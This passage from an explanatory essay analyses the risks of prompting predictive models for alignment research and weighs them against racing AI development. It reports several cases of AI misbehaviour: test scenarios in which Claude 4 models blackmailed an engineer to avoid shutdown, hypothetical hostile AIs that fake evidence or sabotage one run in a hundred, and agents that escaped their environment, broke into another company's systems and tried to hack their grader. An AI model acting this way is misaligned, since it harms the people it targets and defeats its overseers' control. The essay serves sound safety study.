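The two explanations are about equally likely when *h* equals *q*, so *q* limits how unlikely a safe request can be. The relevant *q* is the predictor's own probability, which the operators may not know. It could be quite high by the time anyone has such a good predictor, if only because nobody can be sure what every AI company has built. If harmful AIs are unlikely, forecasts of the future are fairly safe, but so is the future without them. The method is least safe when harmful AIs are likely, which is also when people most need it.

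### What could lower the risk

Operators can describe a world in which AI is rarer. Hubinger and colleagues suggest prompts in which a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or even a nuclear war that enough alignment researchers survive. Such prompts make it less likely that somebody builds a harmful AI during the simulated years, but they don't rule out that a harmful AI already exists and has faked the evidence of the disaster.

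The disaster also makes the human explanation less likely. Suppose humans would produce the research 10% of the time and the disaster has an independent 1% chance. The chance of both is 0.1%, so the probability that an existing harmful AI wrote the research rises from 1% to 50%. The precaution is worth taking only if it removes more risk from the simulated future than it adds this way.

Training the predictor only on older data lowers *q*, because a harmful AI was less likely to exist then. If *q* falls a hundredfold, a request for research that humans had a 0.1% chance of producing carries a risk of about 1% instead of 50%. But this restriction also leaves less training data and fewer useful requests.

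The most questionable assumption is that the harmful AI would fake the text the operators ask for. It would have to anticipate the request and care about deceiving these particular people. Hubinger and colleagues accept that if the AI would fake the text less reliably, the limit falls in proportion. An AI that fakes it one time in a hundred has the same effect as making *q* a hundred times smaller.

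The formula also leaves out harmless explanations. A text that announces a full solution to alignment may be an April Fools' joke or the work of an overconfident person. Operators can exclude these explanations by adding endorsements from known researchers, news reports and detailed technical reviews to the prompt. But an AI that can fake anything can fake this evidence too, so human success and deception, the two possibilities in the table, both remain.

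Since 2026, impressive research could also plausibly have come from a well-behaved AI. Suppose such systems have a 1% chance of producing a result that humans would have a 0.01% chance of producing. The probability that the author is harmful then falls from 91% to 9%. But the author is still almost certainly an AI, so the operators now depend on how the predictor models the behavior of ordinary AIs.

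### Asking for no more than the model can deliver

Hubinger and colleagues advise operators never to request work beyond what the model can produce. A model's research might be no better when the prompt describes a one-in-a-thousand human achievement than when it describes a one-in-a-hundred one. In that case, the operators would gain nothing from the harder request, which raises the chance of a harmful author from 9% to 50% in the table.

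A weak predictor is not necessarily safe either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human alignment researcher who does their best to act like a hostile superintelligence. Nobody should trust that person's advice, even though they are no smarter than other people, and hundreds of such people could be a serious threat.

The proposed way to choose how good the requested research should be is to write a series of less and less likely prompts, measure the quality of the results, and stop when it no longer improves. This is hard for alignment research because people must be able to judge the research reliably. It is also risky because somebody will have read the output before anyone knows that the prompt went too far. Operators could measure the model on mathematics instead, but they would have to assume that its alignment research stops improving at the same point.

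Developers can also ask the predictor an easier question. People are more likely to work out how to prompt predictors safely than to solve alignment as a whole, so the predictor is more likely to simulate human authors if asked for a safe prompting method. The simulated researchers might conclude that there is no safe way to get powerful work out of a predictor. A developer would do better to learn that before it has used up its lead over competitors on the plan.

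Even careful prompts stop working past the max-human level, which is the best that any group of people could achieve. No human could have written such research, so *h* is zero and the formula gives a 100% probability that a harmful AI wrote it, however small *q* is. The actual probability might be lower, since a well-behaved AI could also have written it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore don't offer conditioning as a permanent solution. They hope that the first models able to transform the world will be useful below this level, and that people can use those models' work to align the next ones.

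### Why extra hours also carry risk

Asking for ordinary research keeps the risk of each output low, but a field that lacks researcher hours needs many outputs. If each run has an independent 1% chance of forecasting a harmful AI, the chance that at least one of 100 runs does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Making requests very easy doesn't remove this problem. Even if humans were certain to produce the text, the formula would still give a harmful author a probability of *q*. If *q* is 0.1%, the chance of at least one harmful author is about 10% over a hundred independent runs and about 63% over a thousand.

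In the Bayes example, the runs are independent because the predictor's evidence leaves open whether a harmful AI exists, so each run is a new draw. But the predictor might have enough evidence to determine the answer, even if the operators don't know it. Then either every run forecasts a harmful AI or none does. If the operators think there is a 1% chance that every run forecasts one, that chance is the same for a hundred runs as for a hundred thousand.

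The expected number of bad outputs in 100 runs is one in both cases. Shared risk is better if a single bad output is enough to cause a catastrophe. Independent risk can be better if people compare the outputs and follow the majority, since most will be good. Hubinger and colleagues mention such voting but warn that it fails if merely producing the forecast is dangerous, for example because the simulated AI tries to hack the computers it runs on.

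Correlation between runs makes a rare idea harder to find, but it can reduce the total risk. Ideally, operators would vary the researchers and approaches between runs but give every run the same description of a safe world, so that the runs share the same risk.

Research that people cannot split into smaller tasks is harder to obtain safely. A long forecast gives a harmful AI more simulated time to appear. A chain of short forecasts, each starting from the previous result, describes a sequence of events that becomes less likely with every step. Suppose each stage asks for an advance that humans would have a 10% chance of making in time. By the fourth stage, the chance that humans would make all the advances is 0.01%, and the probability that a harmful AI wrote the research has risen from 1% to 9%, then 50%, then 91%. The real figures would be worse, because each prompt presents a year's research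 as if it had appeared overnight.

The predictor may correctly infer that a predictor like itself wrote the earlier stages. Hubinger and colleagues still consider this dangerous, because it may not expect such a system to be aligned. Research hours that must be done in sequence therefore carry more simulation risk than the same number of hours spent on separate problems.

### Whether current models are still predictors

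All of this assumes a model that predicts text, but the models that do research in 2026 have also been trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues ask whether such training only conditions the predictor, as a prompt would, or turns it into an agent with its own goals.

There is a mathematical case for the first answer. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original predictions while they reward it. In theory, the best model under this arrangement satisfies

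P_new(text) ∝ P_old(text) × e^(reward/*β*)

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original predictor as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If *β* is 1, one extra point of reward makes a text 2.7 times as likely relative to others. If *β* is 0.1, it makes the text about 22,000 times as likely. Heavy training with a weak penalty thus resembles a prompt that describes something extremely improbable, which is the kind of request that brings in AI authors.

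The formula describes an ideal result that real training may not reach. Hubinger and colleagues worry that training could lead a model to choose its own actions using the same mechanisms it uses to predict goal-directed people.

Some later evidence supports the conditioning view. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that models learn to simulate many characters from text, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. For example, a model trained to slip security flaws into code will express a desire to harm humans in unrelated conversations. This doesn't happen if the users in the training examples ask for insecure code. The training seems to change the model's estimate of what kind of character it is writing, much as a prompt changes its estimate of who wrote a paper.

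Outside the chat format, these models still behave a lot like predictors. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats as plain text, it continued the text as if the request were part of a programming file.

Other results don't fit a pure predictor. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether to ask for help with a harmless probability puzzle (heads) or with poisoning a city's water supply (tails). When asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its later training, the same model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50% in many variants of this test. Marks and colleagues conclude that it is somewhat too strong to say that later training is only conditioning.

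In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' predictions, meaning how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next words. Models with later training had three to four times lower entropy on text they had written themselves than on other text. The purely predictive version of Llama 3.1 they tested had almost the same entropy on its successor's text as on text by other AIs.

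In a model with published intermediate versions, this effect appeared when the developers trained the model on example conversations, and reinforcement learning later widened it. Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret their results as a shift from simulating a character towards acting as one. This matters for chains of forecasts because a model that recognises its own earlier output may no longer treat it as a record of what a human wrote.

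None of this shows a coherent agent with hidden aims, and in 2025 Hubinger thought models were still mostly predictors. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he lowered his estimate of the chance that initial training alone would cause catastrophic misalignment from 5–10% to 1–5%. He thinks small amounts of reinforcement learning bring out a character the model can already simulate, but a lot of training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, could create an agent that pursues its own goals. In early 2024, he put the chance of a catastrophe from this at 20–25%.

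Marks and colleagues did not find that their picture became less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded later training, but they call this an intuitive impression and expect such training to keep growing. Current models seem best described as predictors with additions. The Bayes calculation is a rough guide to them, and probably a worse one the more reinforcement learning they receive. It was never meant to describe how even a pure predictor works internally. When a reader of the online version of the paper by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues doubted that models literally infer hidden causes, the reply was that this was only a way of thinking about how a predictor might work.

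### Whether a forecast of a harmful AI does harm

When a model writes a character's words and those words operate tools, the model carries out the character's actions by describing them. It can therefore help a villain, even though a predictor could in principle describe one without helping.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a case of this. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that later training had mostly failed to discourage this, rather than encouraging it by accident. That training had covered conversations but very little tool use, so in the tests the model relied on what stories had taught it about AIs. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

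If stories were part of the cause, better stories should help. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and on fiction about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Improvements of this kind lasted through reinforcement learning.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the influence of text more directly by training small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch. The models differed only in their training text about AI. Each then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

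| Training text about AI | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51% |
| Extra documents about aligned AIs | 9% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. The harmful ones had a weaker effect than these figures suggest, because they made no difference on a second set of questions that the documents didn't cover. After the same later training, the model trained on the harmful documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The good examples helped on both sets of questions, and they still helped after later training.

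These results support the claim that a model's expectations about AIs affect what it does when it plays one, but they test only part of simulation risk. Neither study varied how impressive the requested work was, and neither included a request for alignment research that a hostile AI might have corrupted. A model may also play a hostile superintelligence so crudely that reviewers would catch the deception. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, the stock example from stories of AI takeover.

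Hubinger expects such imitations to become less crude. A weak model that imitates a superintelligence performs badly, so training favours other characters. As the model improves, the imitation starts to earn higher rewards, and training may select it. The resulting character would be based on the model's best guess about real superintelligent AIs instead of science fiction, and it could be much better at hiding its aims. Training would then push the model toward superhuman work even if no user asks for it.

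The model's training text about superintelligence then becomes important. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that most present-day chatbots in the training text are well behaved, while discussions of future superintelligent AIs concentrate on misalignment. The paper predicts that if progress is gradual, evidence about existing systems will count for more when a model estimates how the next, similar generation behaves. Asking for a large jump in ability would lose that advantage.

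Developers now rely on giving the AI character a good example to follow, whereas the 2023 plan was to avoid AI characters and forecast only humans. Commercial assistants present themselves as AIs, so their text has an AI author from the first word. Good examples also have limits. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that training on documents about AI behaviour works well with thorough later training but doesn't make up for gaps in it. When asked, the models could still state the motives they had learned from the documents, so an interview might not reveal those gaps.

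### If the predictor picture fails

If heavy reinforcement learning does produce agents with goals of their own, the sum over possible authors no longer describes the model, and asking for human-quality work no longer offers the protection it does with a predictor. An agent has the same goals whether the request is easy or hard, and it may write like a human researcher only because that earns approval.

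The calculation for many runs also changes. Copies of an agent share its goals, so the main question is whether all of them are hostile or none are, as in the correlated case. But a hostile agent could do honest work in 99 runs and sabotage the hundredth, so a good record would be weaker evidence of safety than it is for a predictor whose bad outputs occur at random.

Asking for superhuman research is still riskier than asking for human-level research, though for a different reason. Developers can't get superhuman research by training an AI to copy people, so they have to reward results better than people's, and Karnofsky and Soares agreed that such training is likely to make an AI dangerous. Human-level research would no longer be a clearly safe alternative, because the agents that do it have also had extensive reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if reinforcement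 learning doesn't simply condition a predictor, developers have no reason to assume that it won't produce deceptive models.

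## What each answer implies for using predictors

Simulation risk alone can't tell operators how much to ask for, because asking for too little is also dangerous if somebody else is about to build an AI that nobody can control. Lucassen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, weigh these dangers against each other. In their model, as Hubinger and colleagues summarise it, a plan can fail in three ways:

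- **Timeout risk:** the operators do too little, and another developer causes a catastrophe before they have a solution.
- **Simulation risk:** they ask for too much, and the predictor forecasts a harmful AI.
- **Other downside risk:** they cause harm in some other way, for example because honest simulated researchers made a mistake.

### Trading one risk for another

If the three risks are independent, with probabilities *T*, *S* and *D*, the chance of success is

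(1 − *T*)(1 − *S*)(1 − *D*)

Suppose timeout risk *T* is 60%, simulation risk *S* is zero and downside risk *D* is 10%. The chance of success is then 36%. If operators can lower *T* by one point for every point they add to *S*, the chance of success rises until *T* and *S* are both 30%, where it is 44%. Lucassen and colleagues therefore see unused room to accept simulation risk in exchange for reducing the other two risks. Operators can use parallel runs or uninterrupted simulated time to lower timeout risk. To lower downside risk, they can ask for a paper that named researchers have approved with high confidence.

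The model also shows when simulating a plan is better than carrying it out. Let *h* again be the chance that humans would succeed if they carried out the plan, and *q* the predictor's prior probability that a harmful AI already controls the data. If *q* is 0.1% and the plan would work one time in ten, the earlier formula for simulation risk gives a 99% chance that asking for the plan's written result produces an honest human answer, because the request excludes the worlds in which the plan fails. This assumes the predictor is good enough to write the answer. Simulation loses its advantage as *q* rises. When *q* is 40%, simulation is better only for plans with less than a one-in-three chance of working, and when *q* is 50% or more, it is never better.

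Some requests are also too unlikely to be worth making at all. Lucassen and colleagues calculate the limit by multiplying the odds of a harmful AI by the odds of succeeding without the request. If *q* is 0.1% and people have a 20% chance of succeeding without the request (odds of one to four), they should never ask for anything less likely than about 0.025%. If their odds are even, the limit rises to 0.1%. So the better people's chances already are, the less they should ask for, and at some point they should stop asking.

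Splitting a request helps only if each part is hard. Suppose *q* is 1% and a plan has two independent steps, each of which humans would achieve 10% of the time. A single request for both steps has a 50% chance of getting an honest answer, while two separate requests have an 82% chance of both getting honest answers. If humans would instead achieve one step 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, a single request works slightly better than two. It has a 90% chance of success, compared with 82% for simulating the hard step and carrying out the easy one.

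### A hundred modest requests or one ambitious request

The best choice depends on what alignment lacks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose *q* is 0.1%. Operators can either make 100 modest requests, each for research that humans would produce half the time, or make one ambitious request for a result that humans would produce 1% of the time.

The ambitious request has a 9% chance of a harmful author, and a modest request has a 0.2% chance. Over 100 modest runs, the chance of at least one harmful author is about 18% if the risks are independent, but stays at 0.2% if all runs share the same risk. Suppose that using either kind of research also carries a 10% downside risk.

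The remaining numbers are the chances of finishing in time if nothing else goes wrong. Without a predictor, the assumed chances are 20% if the field lacks working hours, 10% if it lacks ideas that a few humans could have, and 2% if it lacks ideas that no human could have. The modest requests raise these to 60%, 12% and 3%. The ambitious request raises the first only to 35%, because most of the ordinary work remains, and the second to 50%. In the third case, the ambitious request is for something no human could write, so the formula gives a 100% chance that the author is harmful.

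The overall chances of success are then:

| What alignment lacks | No predictor | 100 modest requests, independent risks | 100 modest requests, shared risk | One ambitious request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher hours | 20% | 44% | 54% | 29% |
| Ideas a few humans could have | 10% | 9% | 11% | 41% |
| Ideas no human could have | 2% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

Modest requests are best if alignment lacks research hours. The ambitious request is best under the weak insight limit and worst under the strong one. So believing that alignment needs more insight is a reason to ask a predictor for more only if some human could supply that insight.

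Operators won't know which row describes their situation. If they have narrowed it to the first two, they should prefer modest requests when they are at least 67% confident that alignment lacks hours, or 54% if the runs share their risk. These thresholds depend on the invented numbers, and *q* matters a great deal. If *q* is 1% instead of 0.1%, a hundred modest requests with independent risks leave a 7% chance of success in the first row, much lower than the chance without the predictor.

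### If alignment lacks researcher hours

Human-level assistants are most useful in this case. In the example, an ambitious request carries about 45 times the risk of a modest one, so it would have to replace about 45 modest ones to be worth making. Few single results save that much work. Carlsmith points out that with AI at the level of top human experts, the field could do at least as well as with human labour alone, but much faster, which is enough if the field lacks only researcher hours.

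Lucassen and colleagues give an example of how valuable saved time can be. They suppose that, on average, alignment research will take 35 years and AGI will arrive in 25, each with a standard deviation of five years. If the two dates are independent, alignment research has about an 8% chance of finishing first. Using simulations to save five years raises this to 24%, and saving ten years raises it to 50%.

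Saving ten years would then be worth a simulation risk of up to 84%. This follows from the arithmetic, but the result should make people wary of using the model this way. Someone who is pessimistic enough about the alternative can justify almost any risk, and here the pessimism rests entirely on two forecasts of dates decades away.

### If only a few people could have the ideas

Under the weak limit, an option missing from the table may be better than the ambitious request. Operators could make 100 modest requests for the everyday work of one of the few researchers who might have the missing ideas. Each request is only for something that person would plausibly write anyway, so the simulation risk stays low.

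If simulating a rare researcher worked as well as modest requests do in an hours-limited field, the chance of success would be 54% with shared risk, compared with 41% for the ambitious request. But if the model has learned only how a typical researcher works, the chance falls to 11%. Simulating the rare researcher is therefore better than the ambitious request only if the model is at least 70% likely to have captured what makes that person unusual. If the risks are independent, that likelihood must be at least 91%.

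This makes records of how such people think very valuable, including their abandoned drafts and arguments with colleagues. Lucassen et al. note that operators can only get text from a simulated world. A simulated researcher's skill therefore doesn't transfer to real people unless somebody can write it down. Lucassen et al. suggest asking for an extended interview with a great researcher.

They also suggest using hindsight. Suppose the field chose agenda A over agenda B for accidental reasons, and people now know that B would have worked. A predictor trained only on data from before the choice would assign a fairly high probability to the field choosing B, so asking it for the results of that choice adds little risk.

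Operators should also avoid asking for more detail than they need. Suppose at most one of four researchers will have the idea, and each has a one-in-eight chance of being the one. A request that names one of them has an *h* of 12.5%, while a request that leaves the name open has an *h* of 50% and about a quarter of the risk. A commenter proposed choosing the name at random so that a harmful AI couldn't anticipate the request, but a reply showed that in simple cases this is no safer than leaving the name open.

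### If no human could have them

Under the strong limit, predictors of humans help only a little. Hubinger and colleagues list some uses that don't require solving alignment. If a predictor forecasts ruin after somebody releases a powerful AI, people can probably trust the forecast, and it might persuade the developer to stop, but they can't trust a forecast that the world will look fine, since the AI may be faking the evidence. A predictor could also help people find arguments for slowing down, though Hubinger and colleagues warn that it might produce convincing arguments for false statements. They add that each strange action people take on a predictor's advice makes the world look more as if a hidden AI were steering it, which makes later requests riskier.

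Since predictors can't supply the missing ideas, people have proposed other ways to get them, or to do without them for longer.

**Raising human intelligence.** A commenter on *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* describes MIRI's position as a slim hope that nobody builds superhuman AI until there are researchers significantly smarter and wiser than today's. This resembles Vinge's suggestion of rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up. The commenter agrees with the position but expects getting such researchers to take centuries, unless technology for improving human cognition proves much easier to develop than most people think. Hubinger and colleagues mention that a predictor might help develop whole brain emulation. A faithful copy of a human brain could speed up alignment research by thinking faster than the original, but it would not think any better.

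**Slowing AI development.** Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He now calls current models a gold mine of insight and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His argument relies on adding researcher hours. In Lucassen and colleagues' example, a two-year delay raises the chance of finishing in time only from 8% to 13%. The delay would raise that chance much more if automated researchers could fit decades of today's work into those two years.

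Delay also gives people with rare insight more time to enter the field. Under the strong limit, delay helps only if something else arrives in the meantime, such as better human minds. That could take far longer than the slowdown Amodei has in mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also from 2026, he rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

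Amodei hopes that a leading company can move its competitors towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), who is more cautious, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that such a company also draws them into a race to superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate".

Developers can also train AI agents by rewarding results instead of having them imitate humans. In mathematics, AI systems trained this way have had ideas that people had missed for decades. Leike's scoring guides would bring some of this training to alignment research, but the people who write them must be able to recognise good results, which is hardest for ideas beyond any human's. Such training may also make AI systems dangerous, as Karnofsky and Soares agreed.

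An incident in the summer of 2026 gave this worry some support. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei adds that they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. A developer that relied on such agents for alignment research would first have to solve part of the problem it wanted them to work on.

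### Faster capabilities research

Whatever alignment lacks, a good predictor is also useful to people who want to make AI more capable. Hubinger and colleagues expect powerful predictors to shorten the time until AGI considerably. Developers may not need more research to make AI more capable, since they could train a model to choose actions that the predictor expects to have consequences a human would approve of. By the time a predictor can forecast a full solution to alignment, there may be very little time left to use it before AGI.

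Whether assistants help alignment research finish in time depends on how much they speed it up relative to capabilities research. Suppose alignment needs 20 years of work at today's pace, and dangerous AI is ten years away. Without assistants, researchers would finish half the work before dangerous AI arrives. If assistants make both kinds of research ten times faster, dangerous AI arrives after one year, and researchers have again finished half the work. If assistants speed up capabilities research tenfold but alignment research only fivefold, researchers finish a quarter.

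The slower case is plausible because capabilities research has better measures of success, including the companies' own revenue.

There are also reasons to expect assistants to help alignment more than capabilities. A commenter on *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* thinks safety research is shorter of labour relative to computing power than capabilities research is. In principle, researchers could do much of the theoretical work without running experiments, while a shortage of chips would hold back capabilities. Alignment might also have a solution that keeps working as models improve, whereas capabilities researchers always need better algorithms. These advantages are largest if alignment needs more hours of work. If it needs an idea that the assistants can't produce, they speed up capabilities without making progress on the central problem.

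Careless use is another danger. Once one company has built a predictor, others can build similar ones, and trying a risky prompt takes very little effort. Hubinger and colleagues imagine that even someone on a careful team might ask about their great-grandchildren, or about stock prices in the year they plan to retire, and get text from a manipulative AI in response.

### Whether companies would spend the labour on alignment

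Michael Dickens, who wrote the post that this commenter answered, doubts that companies would use human-level AI mainly for alignment. They already employ many human researchers but assign only a small percentage of them to alignment, and he sees no reason why they would treat AI researchers differently. He predicts that when the first company has human-level AI, its nearest competitor will be a few months behind at most, so the company will again say that it must keep advancing capabilities.

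Dickens considers the reply that companies will change course once their models are nearly dangerous, but he would find this easier to believe if they already put safety ahead of capabilities. The commenter answers that companies may not have to change course. A company that always spends 5% of its resources on alignment would still get more and better alignment work as its AI improved, and this might be enough to keep up. The commenter agrees that a larger share would probably improve the odds, and that pausing capabilities for a few years at that point would help enormously.

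Anthropic's figures partly support Dickens. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company began publishing how it divides its computing power. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

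Later events count somewhat against him. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. The company also delayed the initial training of its next models by at least six weeks. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future ones. So at least one company has given up some speed for safety before a law required it. But six weeks is short compared with the years that alignment may need, and there is a limit to how much one company can slow down while others continue.

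Many people inside these companies think the companies cannot solve this alone. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Their statement describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. In November, Amodei called for legislation including a speed limit on AI improving itself, which would also bind his competitors.

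Rules could also address the division of labour directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log how they use their computing power and shift much of it away from capabilities. In the paper's example, the share for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. Companies would have strong reasons to mislabel their work, but Dean and Larsen argue that thorough audits could keep the error to about 6%.

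*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates what such a shift might achieve. In its economic model, a company moves computing power from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point. The model assumes that more computing power for safety research produces knowledge that makes AI safer, which is reasonable if alignment lacks researcher hours. If it instead lacks ideas that neither today's researchers nor their simulated copies can have, the same computing power would reduce the risk much less.
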